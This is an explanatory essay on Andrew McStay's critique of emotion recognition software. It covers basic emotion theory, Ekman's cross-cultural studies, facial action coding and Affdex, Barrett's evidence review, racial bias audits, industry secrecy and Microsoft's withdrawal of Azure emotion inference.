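# Andrew McStay's critique of the science behind emotion recognition technology

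## Basic emotion theory and how companies turned it into software

Emotion recognition technology uses signals from a person's face, voice, words or body to infer what that person feels. Andrew McStay, Professor of Technology and Society at Bangor University in Wales, argues that commercial systems that read faces rest on a weak theory of emotion associated with the American psychologist Paul Ekman. He also argues that many of the harms would remain even if the software became accurate, so the weak theory is not the main problem.

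McStay directs the Emotional AI Lab at Bangor and helps to write rules for the industry he criticises. Tech Policy Press' contributor profile, *Andrew McStay*, names him as chair of IEEE 7014.1-2026, a voluntary technical standard on machines that imitate empathy. Most of his critique appears in five works. McStay (2018), in *Emotional AI*, gave a chapter to facial coding, the commercial practice of detecting facial movements by camera and assigning them emotion labels. *Emotional AI and EdTech*, a 2019 journal article, applied the argument to schools. McStay (2022), in *Automated empathy in education*, wrote about classrooms again but used the broader term "automated empathy", which covers systems that judge attention, intention and other mental states as well as "emotional AI", meaning systems that sense, classify and respond to emotion. The book *Automating Empathy* (2023) treats the belief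 that one can read feeling off the body as a faulty premise, but is mostly about ethics. *Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy* (2025), which he wrote with his colleague Vian Bakir, deals with the European Union's AI Act and with systems that respond to feeling without labelling it.

### The theory and its evidence

According to basic emotion theory, people share a few universal emotions, each with a characteristic facial expression. McStay traces the idea from the French neurologist Duchenne de Boulogne through the psychologist Silvan Tomkins to Ekman and his collaborator Wallace Friesen. Duchenne photographed patients' faces and published the results in 1862. In *Hello Automated Empathy* (2021), a short article in the magazine Technology and Society, McStay credits Duchenne with a taxonomy of expressions that still informs computer vision.

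Tomkins supplied the mechanism for basic emotion theory. In the historical study *Labels and Emotions*, Alexander Campolo explains that Tomkins thought each basic emotion has an inherited "affect program" below the cortex, which sends distinctive instructions to muscles and glands. Many different triggers can start the same program. Tomkins also thought that the face shows the result faster and more precisely than the internal organs do, much as fingers move more finely than the arm. On this account, an observer can learn what someone feels without knowing what the feeling is about. McStay, by contrast, describes emotion as a state that follows from appraisal, a person's evaluation of what a situation means for them.

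Ekman turned Tomkins's ideas into experiments. Ekman (1993), in *Facial Expression and Emotion*, recalls that when he started in 1965 most psychologists considered the face a poor source of information, and a culture-bound one. Tomkins persuaded him otherwise and helped him design his first cross-cultural studies. (Tomkins was advising another psychologist, Carroll Izard, on similar studies at the same time, and told neither man about the other.)

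The best-known of these studies involved the Fore people of Papua New Guinea. Ekman wanted participants who had seen little or no Western film and photography, so that they could not have learned the expressions from it. In the first study, published in 1969, he and his colleagues went through about 3,000 photographs of posed faces and selected those they judged to show a single pure emotion. All the people pictured were white; some were actors and some were mental patients. Participants in the United States, Brazil, Japan, New Guinea and Borneo viewed each face on a slide and chose one of six emotion words in a language they knew. *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, a university textbook chapter, reproduces the percentages, some of which appear here.

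| Face shown | United States | Japan | Fore, answering in Pidgin | Fore, answering in Fore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 97 | 87 | 99 | 82 |
| Fear | 88 | 71 | 46 | 54 |
| Disgust or contempt | 82 | 82 | 29 | 44 |
| Anger | 69 | 63 | 56 | 50 |
| Surprise | 91 | 87 | 38 | 45 |
| Sadness | 73 | 74 | 55 | 56 chose "anger" |

*Percentage of participants who chose the expected word, except in the last cell.*

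Someone guessing among six words would be right about 17% of the time, so nearly all the Fore results beat chance. Except for happiness, they were also far below the American results, and most of those who answered in Fore mistook the sad faces for angry ones. The researchers attributed the gap to language barriers and an unfamiliar task.

For the second study, in 1971, Ekman and Friesen dropped the word list. They told each participant a short story and asked which photograph went with it. In the sadness story, someone's child or mother had died. In the fear story, a person sits alone in a house in an empty village, with no knife, axe or bow, while a wild pig stands in the doorway and will not leave. Adults chose among three photographs and did well on most stories, picking the happy face for the happiness story between 86% and 100% of the time. They did poorly on the fear story whenever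 a surprised face was among the choices. When the alternatives were surprise and sadness, only 28% of adults picked the frightened face, fewer than the one in three expected from guessing. Children scored higher, but they chose between only two photographs, and none of those who heard the fear story had to tell fear from surprise. Several of the stories also contained the emotion word itself ("he is happy", "feels very sad"), so participants may have been matching faces to words as much as to situations.

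Ekman concluded that the expressions are universal. In 1993 he defended the claim by setting critics a demanding test. They would have to find a picture that 70% of one culture judged to show one emotion and a similar share of another culture judged to show a different one, and he said nobody had. The 1969 sad faces come fairly close, with 73% of Americans choosing sadness and 56% of one Fore group choosing anger, but the second figure is too low to meet the test. Facial coding firms had reason to heed a caution in the same article, where Ekman wrote that studies of faces out of context establish "what the face can signal, not what information it typically does signal".

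People do not show their feelings in the same way everywhere. Ekman explained this with display rules, which are learned norms about who may show which emotion, to whom and when. In his account, these rules change the expression but not the underlying emotion. He added that brief, fragmentary signs of a concealed feeling can still escape through the face or voice, which he called leakage. McStay named his 2018 chapter on facial coding "Leaky Emotions". The idea has commercial appeal because an advertiser who believes this has a reason to film viewers as well as ask them what they thought.

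### From movement to emotion name

Ekman and Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System (FACS) in 1978 to measure expressions. It breaks down any visible facial movement into numbered action units, each tied to a muscle or group of muscles. Action unit 1 raises the inner brow, 6 raises the cheek, and 12 pulls up the corner of the lip. Counts of the units range from 33 to 46, depending on the version and who is counting. An earlier scheme from 1971 had linked movements directly to emotions, based partly on the researchers' intuitions and what they saw in a mirror, but FACS dropped that link.

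FACS is a system for describing facial movement. Erika Rosenberg, who edited the standard collection of FACS research with Ekman, writes in *FACS Background* that coders "do not make emotion judgments" and that any interpretation comes after the coding. She adds that most facial behaviour probably does not express an inner state.

Naming the emotion is a second step. For this, Ekman and Friesen also produced EMFACS, a guide that matches combinations of action units to emotions. In the *FACS Guide*, a brochure from Noldus, the Dutch company behind the FaceReader software, units 1, 4 and 15 together (inner brow up, brow down, lip corners down) are "typically associated" with sadness. Units 6 and 12 are the usual combination for joy. In *Automated Face Analysis for Affective Computing* (2014), Cohn and De la Torre, who build such systems, describe these mappings as hypotheses and doubt that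 expressions and emotions correspond one to one. They note that a smile with raised cheeks conveys enjoyment, but the same smile with the head lowered and turned aside conveys embarrassment.

McStay's 2019 article does not always distinguish coding facial movements from inferring emotions, so a reader could conclude that FACS itself assigns emotions. The mistake is common (the textbook chapter makes it too), but it affects the scope of his critique. Software may detect a raised lip corner correctly and still be wrong to infer happiness. Evidence against the inference does not undermine the coding, and a good deal of research uses only the coding.

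### One face through the software

McStay's example in 2019 was Affdex, a product of the American company Affectiva. Suppose a woman has agreed to let her laptop's camera run while she watches an advertisement, and she smiles.

The software first finds her face in the video frame, then marks landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the outline of the mouth. *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas* (2026), an experiment that used Affdex, reports 34 landmarks. The software uses the landmarks and the surrounding skin texture to work out which action units are active, in this case 6 and 12.

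This third stage depends on people. Before the software was released, human coders marked the facial actions in tens of thousands of images, and a learning algorithm adjusted its settings until its output matched their labels. When the woman smiles, the program uses those settings to compare her face with the images indirectly, without looking them up. Any faults in the human labels carry over into the settings too.

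In the last step, the software names an emotion. Affdex in those years followed EMFACS in combining the action scores into seven emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and contempt. Ekman had called the evidence of a universal expression far less certain for surprise and contempt. The woman's result might be "82% happy", a figure invented for this example. Affdex scored each expression from 0 for absent to 100 for present, so the 82 would describe how well her face fits the pattern for joy, not the probability that she is happy or how happy she is.

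Software can then act on the number. *How to emotion enable your app*, a developer guide from Smart Eye, the Swedish company that now owns Affectiva, includes sample code for a game that plays one scene if the player's joy score is above 80 and another otherwise. At 82 the woman would get the first scene, whether she was amused, embarrassed or being polite.

*AFFDEX 2.0* (Bishay, Preston and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor to the 2019 version of Affdex. The new system is built mainly on deep learning. It still detects action units and recognises basic emotions, and it adds sentimentality and confusion. iMotions' *Affectiva SDK* page still offers the technology for advertising tests, driver monitoring and health research.

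### Why this theory

McStay thinks companies chose basic emotion theory because it was expedient. In the 2022 essay, he points out that programming a computer to look for facial features and match them to an existing list of labels is fairly easy. Asking whether a handful of emotions can represent all of emotional life, or whether expressions reveal much about experience, would make the product far more complicated. A universal theory also suits a company that wants to sell one product in every country. His main example is Microsoft, whose researchers published on the limits of basic emotion labels in 2018. Its Azure service kept sorting faces into happiness, sadness, anger, contempt, disgust, surprise, fear and neutral until the company announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature.

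The Microsoft case shows that a firm could know of the theory's weakness and carry on, but the essay offers no company documents or interviews to show why. Expedience is a reasonable inference from how well the theory fits the business, but that explanation leaves out the earlier history.

Campolo's history begins with a practical problem in psychology, the slowness of FACS. Coders needed about 100 hours of training, and Ekman's optimistic estimate was that each minute of film took an hour to code. In 1992 Ekman and Terrence Sejnowski, a pioneer of neural networks, helped write a report to the US National Science Foundation on a workshop for emotion researchers and computer scientists. The report explained how a network could repeatedly take a facial image of 30 by 30 pixels as 900 grey values, predict a label, measure its error and adjust itself. The example labels were male and female,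 but action units or emotions could be used instead. The report said repeatedly that the field lacked a large database of labelled faces.

Campolo argues that the two fields fitted together unusually well. Both already worked with photographs of faces, and Ekman's experiments had asked people to give each picture one label from a short list, which is almost the same task a classifier performs. Scientists trying to save labour were the first to find the theory convenient for machine learning, before any company had a product to sell. This supports McStay's point about ease of programming more than his point about global markets, which can explain why firms kept the theory but not how it got into the software.

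Some of the research between Ekman's early work and the emotion label on a screen classified facial movements rather than emotions. In *Classifying Facial Action*, a paper from the mid-1990s, Bartlett, Viola, Sejnowski, Ekman and colleagues trained networks to recognise six movements of the upper face. Their best system was right 92% of the time on people it had not seen before, compared with about 74% for untrained humans. Other computer scientists were already sorting faces into categories such as happy or sad, but Bartlett's group explicitly chose not to. They thought those categories lost too much, because real faces produce thousands of expressions, including blends of emotions and attempts at control. They expected to connect the movements to emotional states later, using behavioural research that psychologists had already scored with FACS. Affdex later made that connection by giving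 programmers seven emotion labels with a score for each, which they could use without any training in faces.

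## What McStay takes from Lisa Feldman Barrett

McStay relies on *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of the psychological evidence, on the question of how often emotion labels are right. It was published in 2019, the same year as his article on schools, and examines whether facial movements are a sound basis for inferring what someone feels. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the lead author, is a psychologist at Northeastern University in Boston and a long-standing critic of basic emotion theory. She wrote it with Ralph Adolphs, Stacy Marsella, Aleix Martinez and Seth Pollak.

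The journal's editors had picked five authors who disagreed with one another, according to *Expression of Doubt*, a 2020 Nature feature reprinted in Scientific American. The five read about 1,000 papers over two and a half years. They tested the "common view" that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a distinctive facial configuration, which people produce reliably and others can read. They associated this view with a simplified version of basic emotion theory and said they were not judging Ekman's own version. Facial coding companies sold something close to the simplified version, so the review suits McStay's purpose well.

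### Why reliability is not enough

Someone who sees a smile and concludes that the person is happy is making a reverse inference, reasoning from an outward sign back to an inner state. Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for doing this safely. Reliability requires that people usually make the expected face when they have the emotion, and specificity requires that they seldom make it otherwise. Generalizability requires that the pattern hold in other settings and populations. Validity, the hardest condition, requires evidence that the person is in the emotional state, preferably evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Barrett and colleagues assessed the first three and wrote that studies almost never address validity.

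Barrett and her co-authors borrowed their reliability scale from earlier researchers. A rate of 70% to 90% counts as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. Anything lower counts as no support.

An invented example shows why specificity matters as much. Suppose a camera records an office worker at 1,000 moments. She is angry in 50 of them and scowls in 15 of those, or 30%. She also scowls in 95 of the 950 moments when she is not angry, because she is concentrating, puzzled or facing the sun. Software that reported anger at every scowl would be right in 15 of 110 cases, or about 14%.

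Even if reliability were perfect and the worker scowled every time she was angry, most of the software's readings of anger would be wrong. The camera would record 145 scowls, and only 50 of them (34%) would signal anger. The errors come from the 95 other scowls and from how seldom she is angry. Even without perfect reliability, a scowl makes anger nearly three times as likely, since she is angry in 5% of all the moments but in 14% of those when she scowls.

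### What the studies found

Measured rates of reliability are mostly lower than the 30% in the example. The main figures come from a meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 19% of emotional episodes, ranging from 15% to 25% across emotions. In other studies, which measured how closely the intensity of the expression tracked the emotion, the average correlation was weak, at 0.32. An earlier version of the analysis counted partial matches, such as one action unit out of the expected set, and the figures for complete expressions were lower still.

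There is much less evidence on specificity. Most studies of adults do not report how often the face appears without the emotion, so nobody has a good real-world figure to replace the invented 95 scowls. Barrett and colleagues list specificity as "unknown" for adults' facial movements, and McStay's case is weaker here than a quick reading of the review suggests. Some individual studies are telling, though. Researchers who filmed winning judo fighters looked for the smile with raised cheeks that many psychologists take as a sign of real happiness. They saw it in 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in another. Interaction with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

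People are much more consistent when they judge facial expressions than when they make them. A 2002 meta-analysis of 87 studies, with more than 22,000 participants, found strong agreement about faces from the participants' own culture. But 95% of those studies asked people to match posed faces with a short list of emotion words or something similar, and hardly any used spontaneous expressions. When Srinivasan and Martinez let speakers of several languages choose their own words, participants gave the expected label or a synonym 49% of the time for the happy face and 25% for the disgusted one. Even high agreement would not show that the judgments were accurate, because someone posing a fearful face for a photographer is probably not afraid. *From seeing to showing*, an article on the neuroscience of expression, suggests that the early dominance of basic emotion theory may have helped steer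 research towards how people perceive expressions and away from how they produce them.

The evidence from remote societies has the same imbalance. In 2019 the reviewers found no study that had measured spontaneous facial movements during emotion in such a society. Ekman's New Guinea work had mostly tested how people judge photographs, and later studies of judgement gave weaker results. Trobriand Islanders, also in Papua New Guinea, read the wide-eyed, gasping face that Ekman assigned to fear as a threat. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, only 12 of the 27 participants with little outside contact reliably matched that face to a story about fear.

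### The evidence on children

The findings on children matter to McStay because his 2019 article is about software that monitors school pupils. One team filmed one-year-olds in situations meant to produce particular emotions. When the researchers held the infants' arms to make them angry, 24% made the expected face for anger, while 54% made movements assigned to surprise and 25% made those assigned to joy. When a masked stranger approached, 13% made the expected face for fear and 37% made the one for joy.

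Older children do not fit the pattern well either. Another team filmed families at home over four days and picked out situations likely to cause anger, such as squabbles between siblings and arguments over homework. Children scowled in 16% of them and raised their voices in 42%. Children also learn early to manage their faces. In one experiment, preschoolers unwrapped a disappointing present, such as broken sunglasses, and mostly thanked the adult with a smile that emotion recognition software would have counted as joy.

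Part of the mismatch in the infant results could come from the researchers guessing the wrong feeling, since a baby whose arms are pinned may be frightened or confused. Barrett and colleagues themselves criticise the scientists behind other infant studies for assuming anger too readily. Many of the participants in this research were also far younger than the pupils McStay has in mind. The review does cite similar findings from children aged seven to nine discussing a conflict with their mothers, but its authors leave open whether expressions become more reliable as children learn. McStay can fairly use this evidence to demand that a company test its product on pupils before selling it to schools, but the evidence does not establish that a teenager's face is harder to read than an adult's.

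### From the findings to the label

McStay's 2019 argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. One facial movement can express several emotions.
2. One emotion can appear through many different movements.
3. Context decides between the possibilities.
4. A label that software reads from the face alone is therefore unsafe.

The premise that one emotion takes many forms has the best support. It fits the 19% average and the findings of Srinivasan and Martinez, who searched more than seven million images from the internet and found 17 facial configurations associated with happiness, five with anger and only one with disgust. The premise that one movement can express several emotions is plausible and well illustrated, but without the missing data on specificity, nobody can say how often this ambiguity arises.

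Barrett's favourite example of the role of context is a close-up of a woman's face. In *Context Reconsidered* she shows the face alone, then reveals that it belongs to Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. The same facial movements take on a different meaning once the viewer knows about the match. Similarly, suppose the invented office worker is in a bitter dispute and angry half the time, but is as likely as before to scowl when angry and when not. In 1,000 moments she now scowls 150 times in anger and 50 times for other reasons, so 75% of her scowls signal anger. An observer who knows about the dispute can infer more from a scowl, even though her face is no more expressive than before.

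The conclusion follows if "unsafe" refers to judging one person at one moment. It is weaker for averages over many people, because individual errors may partly cancel out. Martinez, who co-wrote the review, told Scientific American that automated detection might reveal something about the average response of a group, such as the audience for an advertisement. A school could not use such an average to determine whether a particular pupil is upset.

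McStay adds that expressions still carry information when the observer knows the context, and the reviewers agree, writing that they are "not suggesting that facial movements are meaningless". He therefore does not reject face reading outright. His position leaves room for companies to add context to their systems, although they would have to collect more data about people to do so.

### Barrett's evidence and Barrett's theory

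Barrett also proposes her own theory, called the theory of constructed emotion. In her account, the brain uses past experience, organised into concepts learned partly from other people, to predict and interpret what is happening in the body and the surroundings. In her view, an episode becomes anger when the brain makes sense of it with the concept of anger, and the brain has no ready-made anger circuit that fires and then moves the face. In a chart of rival theories, Barrett and colleagues place this one at the extreme where episodes of the same emotion have the least in common, in both their visible features and the mechanisms behind them.

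Readers can accept the review's figures without accepting the theory of constructed emotion. A 19% rate of expected faces is compatible with that theory, but also with emotion circuits whose effects people often hide, or with emotions that seldom show on the face. Adolphs co-wrote the review, yet Irish (2025), in *The Universality of Emotion*, a survey of the debate across several disciplines, quotes him in the chapter on the case for universality, as a neuroscientist who holds that emotions evolved and exist across species.

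McStay draws on Barrett's evidence but does not adopt her theory. In 2019 he described himself as a weak constructionist, meaning that he thinks basic emotional behaviour exists but explains little of emotional life. He prefers appraisal-based and dimensional accounts, the latter of which place feelings on scales such as pleasant to unpleasant and calm to excited. Barrett's theory is more radical because it does not require a core of basic emotional behaviour.

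An appraisal theorist can still expect the face to be informative. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes theories in which particular appraisals directly produce particular parts of an expression. Observers work out the appraisals first and then name the emotion. Irish points out that some appraisal theories even keep a limited set of universal emotions. Favouring appraisal therefore does not by itself put McStay at odds with Ekman. They disagree about how much of emotional life a short list of emotions can cover.

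McStay said the review echoed his position, which is true of his practical conclusion but overstated for his theory. Barrett and colleagues also warn technology companies against reading emotions from faces without context. Their review gives his dimensional leanings some support too. Infants' faces seem to signal distress and arousal better than specific emotions, and Hadza participants could tell pleasant from unpleasant faces when they could not reliably separate the emotions. But Barrett and colleagues decided not to choose between theories, and they offer nothing that favours weak constructionism over Barrett's stronger version.

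### What the defenders of universality say

The figure defenders quote most often comes from Ekman's survey, *What Scientists Who Study Emotion Agree About*. He emailed 248 emotion researchers in 2014, and 60% replied. Of those, 88% saw compelling evidence for universals in "any aspect of emotion", and 80% saw it for universal signals in the face or voice. Ekman had James Russell, a prominent critic of his work, check the questions and the selection of participants.

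Fewer respondents saw universals in physiology (51%) or appraisal (44%). Ekman asked only the 74% who had already accepted discrete emotions, at least in part, which emotions researchers had established empirically. Of that group, 91% named anger and 90% named fear, so about two-thirds of all respondents named anger.

A weak constructionist like McStay could have been among the 88% who answered yes to Ekman's question. Irish warns that the figure hides fierce disagreements, including over whether individual emotions are universal. Barrett and colleagues note that Ekman didn't ask how much expressions vary, which determines whether a single label is justified.

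Jessica Tracy, Disa Sauter and two other psychologists replied to the review more directly. According to Scientific American, they objected that it portrays them as believing that each of six emotions has exactly one matching face. Sauter told the magazine that she knew of no researcher in the field who believed this. Tracy added that a few cultures with a different idea of an angry face do not refute universality, given the many studies in which most people recognise one. These are reasonable objections to treating the review as a refutation of modern basic emotion theory, but they do not help the companies. If no emotion scientist believes in a one-to-one mapping, software that depends on one has lost its scientific backing. Sauter and Tracy want a richer set of categories, with happiness divided into states such as joy, pride and compassion, and a product limited to seven labels does not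 provide that.

Newer research has moved away from posed photographs. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used neural networks to analyse 6 million online videos from 144 countries. One network classified facial expressions into 16 types, while other software identified the context, such as a wedding or a sporting competition. Each type of expression was associated with a distinct pattern of contexts, and these patterns were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world. In a commentary in the same issue of Nature, *Debate about universal facial expressions goes big*, Barrett welcomed the scale of the work but did not treat the dispute as settled.

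The study addresses part of the complaint about generalizability, because it covers everyday behaviour on a scale that no earlier researcher had attempted. It does less to address validity, because the network learned its categories from human raters. A face it classed as awe was one that raters would call awe, and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. The study also links faces to contexts across millions of videos, but that link may still be too weak to identify one person's feeling from one face, which is the inference McStay objects to.

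*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) comes closer to studying the feeling itself. The researchers analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions, from North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished emotional experiences. This challenges the view that faces reveal next to nothing, which McStay does not hold. Twelve dimensions also describe a face in far more detail than one emotion word from a list of seven.

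Other work has supported Barrett's side. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories. Only fear, happiness and surprise showed even moderate reliability and specificity. Actors may try to avoid clichés, so their faces are an imperfect guide to everyone else's, but these actors were at least trying to make the emotion visible.

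Ekman told Scientific American that his views on universality had not changed. He had also written to several of the largest software companies to ask for evidence that their automated emotion recognition worked, and none had replied.

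## The validity problems McStay finds in commercial systems

Software can match human labels for a set of faces perfectly and still be wrong about what the people pictured felt. Suppose 100 people smile at a camera and 60 of them are happy. If human labellers and the software both mark all 100 faces "happy", the software matches every label but is right about only 60 people's feelings. Further training on those labels will not improve that result.

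A vendor's accuracy figure may be of the first kind. The validation study *Automated facial coding* tested version 6.0 of Noldus's FaceReader on two collections of facial expressions, one from Warsaw and one from Amsterdam. The software identified the intended emotion 88% of the time. Performers had posed the expressions, so the right answer was whatever emotion the performer set out to show. For detecting action units, the software's agreement with FACS coding averaged 0.67, where 1 would be complete agreement. Neither number measures how well FaceReader identifies what someone feels. Emotion Researcher's *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding* makes the general point that labels supplied by actors or outside coders describe expressions. The coders do not know the underlying feeling, and an actor's feeling may have nothing to do with the face.

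Some companies say they have gone further. At a conference in Liverpool in 2020, the Texan firm Zenus used 24 cameras to score visitors for "happiness" and "engagement". Zenus told Scientific American, for *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, that it had validated its system partly through live tests in which people reported how they felt when the camera captured them. Self-reports are imperfect, since people may not know or admit what they feel, but they at least come from the person being scored.

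### From the face to the feeling

McStay's most basic objection is to reverse inference, which here means inferring an emotion from an expression. In the Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, he lists three assumptions behind face reading: that emotion is biologically based, that expressions are universal, and that expressions are causally linked to inner states. He considers the third the most important. Even a proven link from happiness to smiling would not justify inferring happiness from a smile unless smiling were also specific to happiness. Barrett's review found little evidence of such specificity in adults.

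People inside the industry have conceded much of this. In *Designing Emotionally Sentient Agents*, Microsoft researchers McDuff and Czerwinski (2018) wrote that matching signals to emotional states "often requires a many-to-many mapping". They said that a single cue, such as a facial expression, lacks specificity, and recommended combining several kinds of signal with knowledge of the person and the setting.

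Companies could avoid this problem by selling descriptions of expressions and making no claim about feelings. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, urge developers to present the software as a reader of signals that people intend to send. A product that reported "smiling" would be right whenever the person smiled. But companies have not limited themselves to such descriptions. Smart Eye's brochure *Welcome to the World of Affectiva's Emotion Sensing AI* (2025) promotes facial coding to car manufacturers with the question "Is the driver angry or surprised?"

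An unreliable inference can still be useful where mistakes do little harm. The roboticist Ayanna Howard told Scientific American that she uses a modified version of Microsoft's software in robots that teach social behaviour to children with autism. If a robot detects an "angry" face, it changes its movements to calm the situation. Howard defends this use on the grounds that the software is right more often than chance. That level of accuracy may be enough for choosing a robot's next movement, but it would be a poor basis for marking down a job applicant.

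### A short list of emotions

Software can return only the labels its designers gave it. A system with Affdex's seven emotions will score a puzzled pupil for anger, sadness and the rest, but not for puzzlement. McDuff and Czerwinski warned that even the "basic" states are infrequent in many situations, and advised designers to work out beforehand which states people are likely to show.

McStay thinks a fixed list also misses differences between cultures. His example, in the Technology and Society article, is Empath, a Japanese workplace analytics firm that counts sorrow as a basic emotion. He takes this as a sign that both emotions and the ways people express them vary by region. The example is weak because "sorrow" may simply be a translation of a word that other firms would render as "sadness", which is already on Ekman's list, and McStay does not explain how the two differ. To support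 his claim, he would need an emotion that people in one place recognise and report but that the standard labels cannot capture.

He has better evidence that companies might overlook such an emotion if it existed. For *In cars (are we really safest of all?)*, McStay and Urquhart (2022) interviewed 13 experts about cameras and sensors that monitor drivers. Karen Bennet, a data scientist who has worked with North American car manufacturers, said that in her experience developers were not discussing whether emotion labels vary by society. Gary Burnett, an academic specialist in driving, said that manufacturers do most of their research and testing near their headquarters, in places such as Detroit and Munich.

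Companies can add to the lists of states their systems detect, and Affdex has gained two since 2019. But for every new label, a developer still has to decide which faces count as examples. A label for puzzlement, for instance, helps with a puzzled pupil only if someone can say what a puzzled face looks like.

### Whose faces, and who labels them

In his 2019 article on schools, McStay described racial harm from facial coding as potential rather than established. He goes further in his 2022 essay, asking who labels the training faces and whose faces they are, and citing a test of commercial software by Lauren Rhue, an information systems researcher at the University of Maryland.

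Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, compared Microsoft's Face API with Face++, a Chinese service. She used 400 official portraits of professional basketball players from the 2016–17 season, because the men were similar in age, build and clothing and all faced the camera. In *Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test*, published in The Conversation, she describes two smiling players. Face++ gave Darren Collison, who is Black, a smile score of 48.7 out of 100 and Gordon Hayward, who is white, 48.1, but it rated Collison 27% angry and Hayward 0.13% angry.

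Across all the portraits, Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as white players on average, and Microsoft's service rated them three times as contemptuous. Face++ rated Black players angrier at every level of smiling, whereas Microsoft's gap in contempt scores appeared with ambiguous expressions and vanished as the smile widened. McStay summarizes both patterns as a single tendency to see anger, strongest when the face is ambiguous.

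Although Rhue did not know what the players felt, she showed that the software treated similar smiles differently according to race, which is a fault under any theory of emotion. Scientific American reports that she thinks the cause was probably bias in the labelled training images, but she tested finished products and could not inspect those images. Her result describes two services as they were in 2018, and Microsoft has since withdrawn the feature she tested.

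Later researchers have had better access by auditing open systems. Khan and Stinson took two academic models, each trained on a popular collection of internet images, and ran them on a set of faces labeled by perceived race. They sampled the faces to which the models had assigned a negative emotion and looked for smiles. Among white people with a negative label, 23.4% were smiling, compared with 33% of Black people, 35.6% of East Asians and 37.7% of Southeast Asians. Differences for Latino and Middle Eastern faces were not statistically significant, but neutral faces showed a significant gap for every group.

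These percentages give the share of negative labels that fell on smiling faces, not the chance that a smiling person will receive a negative label. If one group smiles more in the test pictures, its share could rise without any bias in the model. The audit is good evidence that such errors persist in research models, but weaker evidence about their size or about any product now on sale.

Khan and Stinson also checked 761 of the training images, which supposedly showed people in natural settings, and judged 40.9% of them posed. They counted a smile as posed if the cheeks were not raised, a rule to treat with caution because the judo winners seldom smiled with raised cheeks. But they also counted film stills and studio-style portraits as posed, and a model trained on many such pictures has been trained on fewer ordinary faces than its makers suggest.

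Only 4% of the sampled images showed people with the darkest skin. *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition* (2023) describes a simulation of the obvious remedy, which is to collect more varied faces. The researchers changed the proportion of one race in the training data while keeping the others equal, then measured the effect on accuracy and fairness. Balancing the data made some difference, but it could not correct for bias in the people who labelled the images. If labellers see anger too readily in Black faces, adding more Black faces gives the model more examples of the same mistake.

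Bias can enter before anyone names an emotion. In a 2020 study described in Scientific American, Carsten Schwemmer and colleagues ran photographs of members of the US Congress through several cloud services. The researchers judged that 86% of the men and 91% of the women were smiling. Google's service applied the label "smile" to more than 90% of the women but fewer than 25% of the men. The software failed to describe the faces correctly, so McStay's critics cannot assume that such software codes facial movements correctly and that only the inference from movement to emotion is in doubt.

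### Secrecy and large numbers

Outsiders can seldom trace such errors to their source, because companies do not publish their training data. McStay and Urquhart wanted to follow data about emotion through the car industry's supply chain, but they found "a highly secretive sector". Every interviewee with direct knowledge of the industry mentioned the secrecy, and Gawain Morrison, founder of the emotion-sensing company Sensum, called the industry "paranoid". McStay and Urquhart attributed this largely to the cost of development and the need to protect a competitive advantage.

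Thirteen interviews, all from the spring and summer of 2020, cannot establish how the whole industry behaves. Five of the interviewees were also working on an IEEE standard for emotion-sensing systems that McStay contributed to, so they may have been more alert to ethical problems than their colleagues elsewhere. The study is more convincing about secrecy, because people who build and sell the systems agreed with the academics. McStay does not claim that companies guard their data because it is biased, only that the public cannot check whether it is.

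Customers may not demand greater accuracy either. Duncan Minty, an insurance ethics consultant, told McStay and Urquhart that an insurer setting prices can accept moderately accurate data as long as its whole portfolio performs well. Rejecting somebody's claim on the basis of emotional data would require more accurate data. A product can therefore earn money for its buyer even if it is wrong about many of the people it measures.

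McStay also objects that dashboards and large numbers of faces make a doubtful method look authoritative. His 2022 essay connects the teacher's dashboard with the tables, charts and curves that nineteenth-century scientists used to record emotion. A line that rises from 40 to 70 looks like a measurement regardless of how it was produced. Counts of faces have a similar effect. Smart Eye cites 12 million face videos from 90 countries to support its claims of "unparalleled accuracy" and fairness across demographic groups.

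Software can learn from varied videos to detect movements on many kinds of face and in poor light. But without a record of what people felt, 12 million videos contain no more information about feelings than a hundred do. A smaller collection in which people reported their feelings would be better evidence.

### Microsoft's retreat

McStay's account, in which Microsoft knew the limits and sold the product anyway, needs qualifying. In the same 2018 article, McDuff and Czerwinski called facial expressions and body movements some of the richest sources of information about emotion. They did not advise Microsoft to stop, and they thought companies could already deploy practical systems if designers allowed for the limitations.

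Microsoft (2022) announced in June that it would retire the Azure Face features that inferred emotional states. It cited the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are, the difficulty of generalising across regions and populations, and privacy. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, new customers lost access on 21 June 2022 and existing customers had until 30 June 2023.

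McStay pointed out that the retirement covered only Azure Face, although many people took it to mean that Microsoft was giving up emotion recognition. Microsoft promised only to "carefully analyze" its other systems that claimed to infer emotional states. In the Emotional AI Lab statement, he wondered whether Azure had been "an easy win", since a faulty product that damaged the company's reputation was not worth keeping. He mentioned a 2020 Microsoft patent for scoring meetings from expressions, body language, tone of voice and other signals. A patent does not prove that a company will build the product, but his reading of the announcement is accurate.

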